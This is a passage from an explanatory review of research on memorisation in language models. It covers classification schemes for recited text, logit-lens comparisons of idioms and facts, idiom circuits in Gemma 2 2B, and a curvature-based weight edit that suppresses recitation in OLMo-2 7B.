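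Another approach is to compare a continuation with and without its prefix. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) counts a training sequence as memorised only if it meets two conditions, where *p* is the prefix, *s* the continuation, and *m* and *n* are thresholds:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

A stock phrase such as "all rights reserved" is fairly probable after many different texts, so it may fail the second condition. But the ratio doesn't exclude text that follows a pattern. The numbers "184 185 186" are unlikely on their own and very likely after "181 182 183", so they would pass even though the model only has to count to produce them.

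### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, made an early attempt to deal with patterns like this. They took the training sequences that Pythia models continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prefix, and sorted them into three classes:

- Recite: the sequence appears more than five times in the training data.
- Reconstruct: it appears less often, but follows a simple template, either repeating or counting upwards.
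- Recollect: everything else.

Recite, Reconstruct and Recollect all involve reproducing a text word for word, so the class called Recite is narrower than its name suggests. In Pythia 12B, Recite covered about 84% of the reproduced sequences, Reconstruct 3% and Recollect 13%. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, Recollect covered only 4.5%. Larger models seemed to retain more texts that were rare in their training data.

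Prashanth and colleagues tested their classes by trying to predict which sequences a language model would memorise. Predictions were mostly more accurate when each class had its own statistical model. For example, extra copies made a rare sequence more likely to be memorised, but hardly mattered once there were more than five. The improved accuracy shows that the classes are useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the language model processes them differently internally.

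In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked for that internal difference in attention weights. For a 64-token sequence, these weights form a 64-by-64 grid showing how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. The researchers treated the grids as images, one per layer, and trained convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images, to predict the class. If the classes involve different attention patterns, the networks should be able to distinguish them.

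They scored each network with F1, which combines the share of its assignments to a class that are correct with the share of that class it finds. For each scheme, they reported the score of the worst class. For the scheme from Prashanth and colleagues, that was Recollect, at 64.7%, because the networks often confused it with the other two classes.

The best of the 54 schemes that Dentan and colleagues tried reached 89.0%. It ignores the number of copies and divides memorised text in two:

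- Guess: the sequence follows a template, or its continuation overlaps heavily with its prefix.
- Recall: everything else that the model reproduces.

"Recall" here means reproducing stored text, not recalling facts. The class is the passage-level counterpart of exact recall in PRISM, because both are meant to exclude what the model could have guessed.

The gap between 64.7% and 89.0% exaggerates the improvement. With unmemorised text counted as a class, the old scheme has four classes and the new one has three, which makes the new task easier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the old scheme scores about 53, the best four-class scheme 64 and the new one 84. The new overlap rule adds little, since a three-class scheme with only the old template rule reached 87.7%. Most of the gain came from no longer sorting by number of copies.

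Dentan and colleagues conclude that many of the passages researchers extract are guesses, and that memorising a text after a few exposures may be an illusion. They also argue that many copies don't produce a different kind of memory, but their own results leave some doubt about that. When they divided memorised text only by whether it had more than five copies, the networks still reached 80.8%. The rarer texts may just be templates more often, but this score means that the number of copies is related to how attention behaves.

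### Sorting six passages

The two schemes often give different results. In this table, the first half of each passage would be the prompt, and the model would have to reproduce the second half.

| Passage | Copies | Class in Prashanth and colleagues' scheme | Class in Dentan and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| News commentary about the Germanwings pilot's possible depression | 783 | Recite | Recall |
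| Biblical list with 12,000 people from each tribe of Israel | 7 | Recite | Guess |
| The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 | Reconstruct | Guess |
| Drawing code that joins R23 to Y3, R24 to Y4 and so on | 2 | Reconstruct | Guess |
| Software build file with a list of similar paths | 5 | Recollect | Guess |
| Bible verse beginning "Strive to enter through the narrow door" | 4 | Recollect | Recall |

Dentan and colleagues give both labels for the Germanwings passage, the drawing code and the build file. The other three passages come from Prashanth and colleagues, and their labels in the last column come from applying the newer rules.

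The build file shows why the Recollect category caused trouble. The file has five copies, just too few for Recite, and its paths don't repeat exactly or count upwards, so it falls into Recollect, supposedly the category for memories of rare text. But each path is nearly the same as the one before, so a model can produce most of the list by copying. The Bible verse may not be rare at all. Only four copies match exactly, but the training data probably contains many slightly different versions.

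The list of tribes moves from Recite to Guess because of the overlap rule. One version of that rule finds the longest series of words that appears in both halves in the same order, allowing gaps. Because "from the tribe of" and "12,000" recur, about two thirds of the words match, which is above the threshold of one half. But the model still has to supply Issachar, Zebulun and Joseph in the right order, and it can't copy them from the prompt. The rule measures how repetitive a text is, not whether a model that had never seen it could finish it, so a passage in the Guess class can still depend on memory for a few decisive words.

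### Why studies disagreed about the layers

The new classes may explain why some researchers traced recitation to low layers and others to high ones. Dentan and colleagues worked backwards through their trained networks to find which attention weights had most influenced the choice of class. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the weights that most influenced the choice of Guess were mainly in low layers, peaking at layer 6. They often linked tokens in the continuation to matching places in the prefix, as expected from copying. For Recall, influence was highest in the final layer, where each token attended to the few just before it.

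On this account, the studies disagreed partly because they sampled different kinds of text. Stoehr and colleagues had linked recitation to a low-layer head, but Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in that study were code, which is full of the regular patterns that put a text in the Guess class. Menta and colleagues reduced recitation by disabling late attention, which would have disrupted the short-range links that mark Recall. Ordinary, unmemorised text depended more on the middle layers, which would explain why the models' benchmark scores held up. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the late links fill in words between those that the prefix triggers, which fits the view of Huang and colleagues that models partly rebuild what they recite.

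This explanation still needs a direct test. A weight that helps a classifier recognise a class may not be one the language model needs to produce the text, and the study didn't disable attention separately for Guess and Recall passages. All the evidence comes from Pythia and leaves out the MLP layers. Guessing also can't account for every low-layer result, because Huang and colleagues' control model already allowed for predictable text.

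## Do set phrases and facts follow the same course through the layers?

"Milk" and "Paris" are each a single word, so researchers can follow both through the layers in the same way. In 2022, Haviv and colleagues did this with idioms and then with facts, and found much the same pattern in both. Their study is the most direct comparison of set phrases and facts, but it used older models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019).

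### Choosing phrases that a model can't guess

Most sentences can continue in several ways. After "to get there fast, you can take this", the next word might be "route", "train" or "plane", and a model could predict any of them from general knowledge of English. To study recall from memory, Haviv and colleagues therefore used only prompts that meet two criteria: only one word can follow the prompt in any context, and no part of the prompt is enough on its own to predict that word. "Crying over spilt" meets both, but "it's raining cats and" fails the second because "cats and" is enough to predict "dogs".

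The researchers collected idioms from three published datasets and a language-teaching website, then applied three filters:

- They dropped idioms of fewer than four words, which made up nearly half the collection. "Break a" could lead to "leg", but also to "window" or "promise".
- They gave fragments of each prompt to four small language models and dropped the idiom if at least three of them could predict the last word from a fragment. "Go back to the drawing board" failed this test.
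- They dropped idioms whose last word was too close in meaning to a word in the prompt, such as "boys will be boys".

This left 814 idioms, a dataset they called IdioMem. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them correctly and GPT-2 large 392. BERT fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it; its smaller version completed 230 correctly and its larger version 305. For each model, the researchers counted the idioms it completed correctly as memorised and the rest as not memorised, though they acknowledge that a model may have stored some of those it got wrong.

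### Promotion, then confidence

Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position where the model makes its prediction. At each layer, they recorded the rank and probability of the word the model finally predicted. They did the same for the idioms the model got wrong and for short extracts from Wikipedia.

For memorised idioms, the average curves had two distinct phases. In the first, called candidate promotion, the word climbed from a rank in the thousands to near the top while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large, this phase lasted until layer 20 of 36, when the probability was still below 0.1. In the second phase, called confidence boosting, the probability rose steeply and ended above 0.6 in all four models. For the other two kinds of text, the phases were much less distinct, and the final probability was only about 0.2.

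The predicted word also started lower for memorised idioms, at an average rank of about 6,000 in GPT-2 medium compared with 3,000 for other text. The researchers suggest that early layers can promote an ordinary next word from local patterns, such as common word pairs, whereas an idiom requires the whole phrase. Idioms varied a lot, however. The researchers sorted GPT-2 medium's memorised idioms into seven groups, and in the largest, which contained 55% of them, the predicted word was already near the top in the first layers. All seven groups showed confidence boosting, but a long climb through the ranks was typical of only a minority of idioms.

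To test whether the layers play different roles, researchers switched off parts of the MLP layers in GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 memorised idioms. Each MLP layer in this model stores 4,096 vectors. They removed either the ten vectors that contributed most to the layer's output or all the others, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Removing all but the top ten from the first layer changed every prediction. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, these removals rarely changed the chosen word, although they lowered its probability by up to 33%.

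They conclude that early layers retrieve the memorised word and later ones make the model more confident in it. But they ran the ablations only on memorised idioms, so the results don't show that early layers matter more for memorised text than for other text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and tested them on a million tokens of ordinary text. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions on this text too, while deleting a middle layer did little damage. They suggest that the first layer extends the step that turns tokens into vectors, in which case any task would suffer without it.

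### The same test on facts

Haviv and colleagues then repeated the logit lens analysis on factual statements in GPT-2 medium. They used LAMA-UHN, a dataset that excludes easily guessed questions, such as those where a person's name gives away the answer. They kept statements that end with the missing word and have one correct answer in the dataset, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is", whose answer is "French". Of 17,855 statements covering 22 relations, the model completed 786 correctly, or 4.4%.

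The correct answers went through the same two phases, and their probability started to rise quickly at about layer 16 of 24. The statements the model got wrong changed only gradually, as the Wikipedia extracts did. The one major difference from idioms was that the average probability of the correct answers fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers.

The researchers suggest that this happened because a factual statement can continue in several ways even when the dataset lists only one. For 82 of the 100 statements they checked by hand, the model's five most probable next tokens included more than one correct continuation. Idioms don't have this problem because their endings are fixed.

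This explains why the final probability is lower for facts, but not why it fell so late. The alternatives were available from the start, yet the model strongly favoured one answer until two layers from the end. A finding by Lad and colleagues might help to explain the timing. In all their models, the final layers contain the most suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens. In some models, including Pythia, the predictions became less certain at the end, possibly because these neurons were reducing overconfidence. If that also happens in GPT-2 medium, it must be selective, because the same model stayed confident about idioms. If the alternatives cause the fall, it should disappear for the 18 statements that have none, but Haviv and colleagues don't report whether it does.

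The researchers point out that the facts also fail the study's own criteria. Besides having several continuations, a factual statement may contain clues to its answer, so a correct completion isn't strong evidence of memory. LAMA-UHN only reduces this problem. A model could still get some statements right by giving the most common answer for each of the 22 relations, without knowing anything about the subjects, and GPT-2 medium got only 4.4% right in total. The exact-recall prompts in PRISM would make a cleaner sample.

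### Would any confident prediction look like this?

The two phases may be partly a consequence of how softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose that 50,000 competing words have scores spread in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that every few layers raise the right word's score by 2. These numbers are invented, but the ranks and probabilities follow from them:

| Score of the right word | Words ranked above it | Its probability |
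|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 0.001% |
| 2 | about 1,100 | 0.009% |
| 4 | about 2 | 0.07% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 21% |
| 12 | 0 | 66% |

In this example, the rank improves almost entirely in the first two steps, and the probability rises almost entirely in the last two. Every layer contributes equally, so the curves alone can't establish that early and late layers have different functions. A memorised idiom that ends at 66% and an ordinary word that ends at 21% differ by a single step. Real models are more complicated because the scores of the competing words also change from layer to layer.

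A classifier that Haviv and colleagues trained also suggests that confidence explains much of the difference. Given the word's probability and rank at each layer, it told a model's memorised idioms from the others with 77 to 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the probability at the last layer alone gave 74 to 83%. The ranks, which define candidate promotion, did much worse on their own. In GPT-2 large, they gave 59.5%, compared with 59.4% for a classifier based only on which tokens the idiom contained.

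Other studies have found similar patterns when the model isn't recalling anything. Chen and colleagues saw the late rise in probability for both memorised and unmemorised text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that on multiple-choice questions, the first half of the network brings the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top ranks, and the second half chooses among them. A patching experiment supports this. When the researchers copied a state from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question at an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, but when they did so at a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

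Answers copied from the prompt can emerge just as late. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average, the models gave the memorised capital in only 30% of cases. In every model family, the logit lens clearly separated the memorised answer from the false one only in the second half of the network. Since "London" comes from the prompt, a late rise can't be specific to memory.

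Final confidence may not fully explain the two phases, because facts showed both even though they ended at a probability of 0.21, about the same as ordinary text. But their probability had reached 0.62 before it fell, so they aren't a clear case of the two phases occurring without confidence. A clear case would require comparing recalled words with equally probable words that the model could work out from the prompt.

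### Similar ranks can have different causes

The evidence for candidate promotion comes from the early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the plain lens greatly underestimates the probability of common words in these layers and fills the top ranks with rare ones. A starting rank of 6,000 may therefore be due more to the lens's errors than to the model's processing.

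Even an accurate rank can have more than one cause. For "The native language of Jean Marais is", the lens decodes the vector at "is". In experiments by Geva and colleagues, information about the relation reached that position before information about the subject. Early layers might therefore move "French" up thousands of places by favouring languages in general, before anything about Marais arrives. Decoding at "is" also doesn't show the lookup at "Marais". In an idiom, "spilt" is both the last word of the phrase and the place where the model predicts "milk", so the lookup and the prediction can happen at the same position. An idiom and a fact could have similar curves that come from these different processes.

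In *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, Dankers (2025) treats the work on idioms and the three steps of factual recall as consistent. Both emphasise the role of early layers in storing memories, while the whole network contributes to the answer. This is a reasonable broad summary, but idioms and facts could still rely on different mechanisms, particularly since Haviv and colleagues never repeated their ablations on facts.

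Facts with multi-token answers allow a comparison that avoids some of these problems. When a model answers "New York City", it has to recall the fact to produce "New", but "York" and "City" then complete a fixed name, much like the end of a set phrase. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* measured this with the tuned lens, which is more accurate in early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Completing a name seems to take fewer layers than choosing it. This could again reflect predictability, since few words can follow "New York". The averages for each position also come from partly different sets of facts.

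### Idiom circuits in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers have to examine a model's components to find out whether idioms and facts share a mechanism. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traces how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, processes eight English idioms. Gomes gave the model each complete idiom and studied how it arrives at the figurative meaning.

For each idiom, he wrote three kinds of sentence: the idiom ("That was a piece of cake"), a corrupted version ("That was a slice of cake") and a plain statement of the meaning ("That was easy"). He then compared the vectors at the last token using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. By layer 4, the idiom's similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6, while the corrupted versions stayed below about 0.45. The model was evidently representing the idiom differently from a literal statement about cake.

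Gomes then used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces the signal on one connection at a time. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match. He patched queries, keys and values separately, using replacements from the corrupted sentence. He kept a connection in the circuit if patching it changed the similarity at layer 4 or 5 by more than a small threshold. He then merged the circuits from several corruptions of each idiom.

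He reports three findings:

1. **Early processing.** Attention combines the words of the idiom in layers 0 to 2, mostly at its last token, and the figurative meaning emerges in layers 3 to 5.
2. **Idiom heads.** A few attention heads matter for several idioms. Head 0 in layer 2 had a clear effect on six of the eight, but it doesn't respond to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom. Queries and keys matched strongly within an idiom, as with "bucket" and "kicked" (70 to 81), and much less across idioms, as with "boat" and "kicked" (0 to 50).
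3. **Augmented reception.** Early processing of one word in the idiom can make later heads attend more strongly to another. In "kicked the bucket", even the word "the" affects how strongly "bucket" attends to "kicked".

The first finding resembles the way Pythia 2.8B recognises an athlete. There, attention in layers 0 and 1 copies "Michael" to "Jordan", and MLP layers 2 to 6 retrieve the sport. In both models, early attention combines the words at the last token of the phrase, and information that no single word supplies appears a few layers later. But Gomes didn't patch the MLP layers. He inferred the second stage from the rise in similarity, so the circuit doesn't show whether an MLP lookup produces the meaning.

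The resemblance also extends beyond memory for phrases. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the same division of labour for single words that a model splits into several tokens. In twelve models, a few early attention heads send a weak signal to the word's last token, and an MLP layer combines the signal with that token. Early layers may simply join neighbouring tokens into larger units, whether words, names or idioms. Gomes did not test ordinary phrases for comparison, so his idiom heads may do this more general job.

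In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how Llama 3.2 1B processes idioms and plain paraphrases. They gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" fits the figurative meaning and "angry" the literal one. Ablating the first MLP layer (layer 0) disrupted both idioms and paraphrases. Ablating the next one harmed the figurative reading of idioms significantly more than it harmed the paraphrases. This suggests that some early processing is more important for idioms, even if the first layer is essential for both.

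These findings concern what an idiom means, while Haviv and colleagues studied how a model finds the idiom's last word. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities, using a last-word test based on IdioMem but with more lenient scoring. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96.4% of the English idioms it could complete and 90.4% of those it couldn't. A model can therefore understand an idiom without being able to finish it, and the Gemma circuits might play little part in producing "milk".

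Gomes searched for circuit components only up to layer 4 or 5, so the circuits also leave out the step that would best distinguish the routes. In factual recall, later attention usually carries the answer from the subject to the end of the prompt. Oh and colleagues traced the information further and found that an idiom's figurative meaning travels partly through the word after it ("because"), while the literal meaning tends to take a more direct path to the prediction. This is a little like extracting a fact from a name, since later positions draw on something the model computed earlier. But the meaning of "kick the bucket" makes many words more likely, including "old" and "sick", whereas completing an idiom requires one exact word.

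## Do recitation and factual recall depend on the same weights?

The idiom studies mostly followed words through an intact model. Researchers can also compare recitation with factual recall by damaging a model's weights and measuring how much of each ability remains. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model that is small by late-2026 standards. They deleted the parts of three MLP layers that least affect the model's error across a large sample of text. Afterwards the model recited very little and lost between a seventh and a quarter of its accuracy on factual questions, but its logical reasoning was about as good as before.

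### Sharp for one text, flat across many

A model's loss on a text is a measure of its error, and it is low when the model gives the true next tokens a high probability. Suppose a researcher changes the weights slightly in some direction, meaning a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. If the loss was at a low point, a step of size ε raises it by about:

change in loss ≈ ½ · h · ε²

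Here h is the curvature along a given direction in weight space. When h is large, a small step in that direction does a lot of damage, and when h is close to zero, even a large step has little effect.

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2024), Garg, Ravikumar and Roy showed that the curvature of the loss around a training image is a good indicator of whether a network has memorised it. The usual explanation is that reproducing one item exactly requires precise weight settings, so small changes to them disrupt it more than they would a general rule.

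Merullo and colleagues measured curvature over many texts at once, which makes directions used for memorised passages look flatter than those used for general skills, instead of sharper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 texts and two directions. One direction matters only for a single memorised passage, where its curvature is 100. The other supports a general skill, such as matching a verb to its subject, and has a curvature of 2 on every text. On the memorised passage, the first direction's curvature is 50 times that of the second. Averaged over all 1,000 texts, it is only 0.1, one-twentieth that of the second.

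Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples largely cancel out in the average. "Are diluted" would be more accurate than "cancel out", because their measure of curvature is never negative for any text. Their argument is also about how widely the model uses a direction, and a rarely used direction might not store any text. A fact that few documents mention should look flat for the same reason as a passage that few documents contain.

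### From curvature to an edit

Measuring curvature in full is impractical. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, and a table of how each pair interacts would need 1.6 quadrillion entries. The researchers therefore used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature).

K-FAC works with two vectors at each token: the activation a that enters the matrix, and the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change with each of the matrix's outputs. Consider the component of the matrix that turns input direction v into output direction u. Its average curvature is:

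average of [(u · g)² × (v · a)²]

K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)²

The two averages need only two much smaller tables, with 16 million and 100 million entries in the example, but using them loses some accuracy. If both directions are active on the same 1% of tokens, each with a squared value of 1, the true average is 0.01, but K-FAC estimates 0.0001. K-FAC therefore makes components that are active only in rare, specific situations look even flatter than they are.

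The edit has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens from the model's training mixture through it, and collect the activations and gradients around each chosen matrix W.
2. Average them into two covariance matrices, A = average of aaᵀ for the activations and G = average of ggᵀ for the gradients.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the average squared strength along it. Call the input directions vⱼ, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the output directions uᵢ, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
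4. Rewrite W in terms of these directions. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ gives the strength with which W turns input direction vⱼ into output direction uᵢ.
5. Give each coefficient a curvature mass, λᵢ × μⱼ. Keep the coefficients with the largest masses until they make up a chosen fraction of the total, set the others to zero, and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the last step. Let the output eigenvalues be 4 and 1, and the input eigenvalues 3 and 1:

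| | Input direction 1 (μ = 3) | Input direction 2 (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Output direction 1 (λ = 4)** | 12 | 4 |
| **Output direction 2 (λ = 1)** | 3 | 1 |

The masses add up to 20, so keeping 60% of the curvature requires a mass of 12. The first coefficient has enough mass on its own, so the edit deletes the other three, which are 75% of the coefficients.

The size of a coefficient doesn't affect whether the edit keeps it. If the four coefficients were 2, 5, 1 and 3 in the order of their masses, the edit would keep the 2 and delete the 5. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public re-implementation for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, includes a variant that multiplies each mass by the size of its coefficient. In this example, the variant would keep both the 2 and the 5. The re-implementation lists figures from the original paper as its expected results, so it doesn't count as a replication.

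Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They kept 60% of the curvature mass and left attention unchanged. They had already found that memorised text uses the flat directions more than other text does. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

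### What survived

The researchers tested recitation on passages from the training data and on historical quotations, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens. It recited 99.9% of both sets before the edit. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of the training passages and 16.1% of the quotations exactly.

General language modelling suffered too. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model seems to be choosing, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on ordinary text. The other abilities fell into a fairly regular order:

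| Ability | Share of original performance kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K, school maths problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | PopQA, factual questions: 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Open-book facts | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source text: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |

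A closed-book test measures factual recall because the model has to answer from its weights. In an open-book test, the prompt includes a text with the answer. The trivia dataset TriviaQA comes in both forms, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Closed-book accuracy fell by 13.2 percentage points, from 78.0% to 64.8%, while open-book accuracy fell by only 4 points from a similar starting level. Most of the damage was therefore to factual recall rather than to the model's ability to understand a trivia question or phrase an answer.

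The effect also varied by type of fact. The researchers tested 26 relations, such as a country and its capital. Accuracy on a country's largest city or a band's lead singer changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% relative to its original level. The researchers attribute this difference to frequency, but note that they ordered the relations by a related measure from an earlier OLMo model, not by exact counts.

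A few sample outputs suggest that frequency may matter for recitation too. The edited model still continued the preamble to the United States Constitution correctly and completed "The quick brown fox jumps". It failed on the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, repeating "toil and trouble" instead of continuing to the line about the fire and the cauldron. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, it put Privet Drive in London and then returned to the original wording. It still named Paris as the capital of France.

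### A continuum of memory, or of fragility?

*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Merullo and colleagues' company, Goodfire, describes a spectrum from pure memorisation to logical reasoning. Factual recall lies in between because it needs specific information but no specific wording. On this view, recalling a rare fact is closer to reciting a passage than recalling a common fact is, because the model uses the rare fact's weights for little else.

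In the edited layers, activations for recited text drew on the flat directions about 1.6 times as strongly as activations for questions from OpenbookQA, a science quiz. Simple arithmetic and closed-book trivia also drew on these directions more than ordinary text did. The tasks that used them most were broadly the ones that the edit harmed most, which is consistent with the damage coming from their loss.

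But the order could also reflect how many correct tokens each test requires. The recitation test requires at least eight in a row, while a factual answer may need only one. If every token had an independent 80% chance of being right after the edit, the model would complete 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of eight-token quotations and answer 80% of one-token questions. Both figures are close to the real results, even though the calculation assumes the same accuracy per token for recitation and recall. The wide gap between them in the table is therefore weak evidence that they depend on the flat directions to different degrees. However, length can't explain why accuracy fell more on closed-book questions than on open-book ones, since both have short answers.

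Arithmetic doesn't fit well with the idea that the spectrum measures memory. The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, yet a model can hardly have memorised every sum. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that calculation may need precise directions that few other tasks use. They also acknowledge that some flat directions could hold sophisticated mechanisms. If so, an ability's place on the spectrum shows how specialised its weights are, and weights can be specialised for things other than memory.

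The differences between facts have a similar weakness. A model may be less confident about a company's chief executive, partly because the post changes hands, so a small loss could cause a wrong answer. Unlike PRISM, the tests also don't separate recall from guessing. An edited model that can no longer recall a country's largest city might still answer correctly by guessing the capital.

The choice of layers also matters. The edit itself needs no examples of memorised text, but the researchers used such examples to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They tried early, middle and late layers, alone and in groups of up to three, looking for settings that suppressed recitation while preserving general performance, so it isn't surprising that recitation suffered most. A search for the layers where the edit does the most damage to factual recall might have selected different ones.

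They also chose late layers. GPT-2 XL and Pythia retrieve facts in early or middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. If OLMo-2 works similarly, an edit to layers 23 to 25 would mostly miss the retrieval and damage a later step, such as turning retrieved information into a confident answer. Recitation and factual recall could share that late step and still retrieve their content in different places.

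### Two other edits

Merullo and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual MLP weights to switch off to raise the loss on a set of passages to forget while keeping it low on a set of ordinary text. The second uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size, without using any data. The researchers then removed the smallest components from the MLP matrices in layer 21.

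| Measure, OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% | Not reported |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% | Not reported |

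The SVD edit suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC did, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a matrix may line up with the strongest directions in its input, in which case the two edits would remove similar things, but they didn't test this directly. Measuring whether the SVD edit harms factual recall as much would be useful, because a similar loss would show that the result doesn't depend on K-FAC.

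BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of training passages almost as completely as K-FAC, but the model kept 98% of its closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA and 97% on PopQA. Recitation can therefore be stopped without losing as many facts as the model lost under K-FAC. At least some of the weights that a model needs to recite a passage can be removed with little loss of factual recall.

That still doesn't show that recitation and factual recall depend on separate weights. BalancedSubnet left 60% of the quotations intact, so it seems to have removed recitation of text like its training examples and much less of recitation in general. Its objective also favours preserving whatever the model needs for ordinary text, which probably includes many facts. When the edited model was given a memorised passage, it often produced "measure measure measure" instead of a plausible alternative. It may have learned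 to disrupt its output when it detects such a passage, with much of the stored text still in place.

The evidence still lacks an edit that removes facts but leaves recitation intact, which would complete a double dissociation. Removing attention heads hasn't settled the question either, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured side effects by how well their models predicted ordinary text, not by their answers to factual questions.

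### Press accounts, and studies of reasoning

Merullo and colleagues deleted a large number of flat components from three layers, and those components contributed to several abilities to different degrees. Some press coverage presented the study as evidence that models have separate pathways for memory and reasoning. Ars Technica ran a report by Benj Edwards headlined *Researchers isolate memorization from problem-solving in AI neural networks* (2025), and Dataconomy's *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased* (2025) refers to the removal of "memorization circuits", although the study didn't trace a circuit.

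The researchers did not erase the model's memory. It still answered most of the factual questions it had answered before, and they do not claim to have fully removed any memorised text. When they shifted the position of the prompt within a passage, the average number of correct tokens rose from 6.6 to 13.3. Dataconomy's figure of 66% for mathematics is the share of the original score that the model kept, not its accuracy.

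Headlines about memory and logic also concern a different division from the one between recitation and facts. Several studies have found signs of a split between recall and reasoning, but they usually take "memory" to mean factual knowledge. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" with sums and logic problems. They subtracted the average residual-stream vector for the memory questions from the average for the reasoning questions:

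r = average vector (reasoning) − average vector (memory)

This direction separated the two kinds of question in four model families, including OLMo-2 7B, and across subjects and languages. The separation was a matter of degree. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along r had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. Programming tasks, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Strengthening or removing the direction changed the models' performance on reasoning tasks, so it has some causal role. But none of the question sets asked a model to recite a passage, so these results don't show where recitation would fall along r.

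Fartale and colleagues selectively harmed recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B through ablations, but they didn't test recitation either. Their summary places recall in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones. Yet when they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, only three layers consistently favoured reasoning, and two of those were layers 1 and 2. Some of their reasoning questions also include the necessary facts. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. That is close to an open-book test, so their result agrees with the better survival of open-book answers in OLMo-2.

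Recall and reasoning can also help each other. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning let them produce facts they could otherwise almost never produce. Much of the benefit came from related facts that a model wrote down while reasoning. Giving it a short list of those facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the gain. Reasoning might likewise recover a fact that the edited OLMo-2 no longer states directly, which would mean that the edit had weakened access to the fact without deleting it.

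### Tests of the curvature argument in 2026

The closest follow-up studied small networks rather than language models. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated each layer's curvature exactly instead of using K-FAC's approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. They then kept only the directions of highest curvature in one layer at a time.

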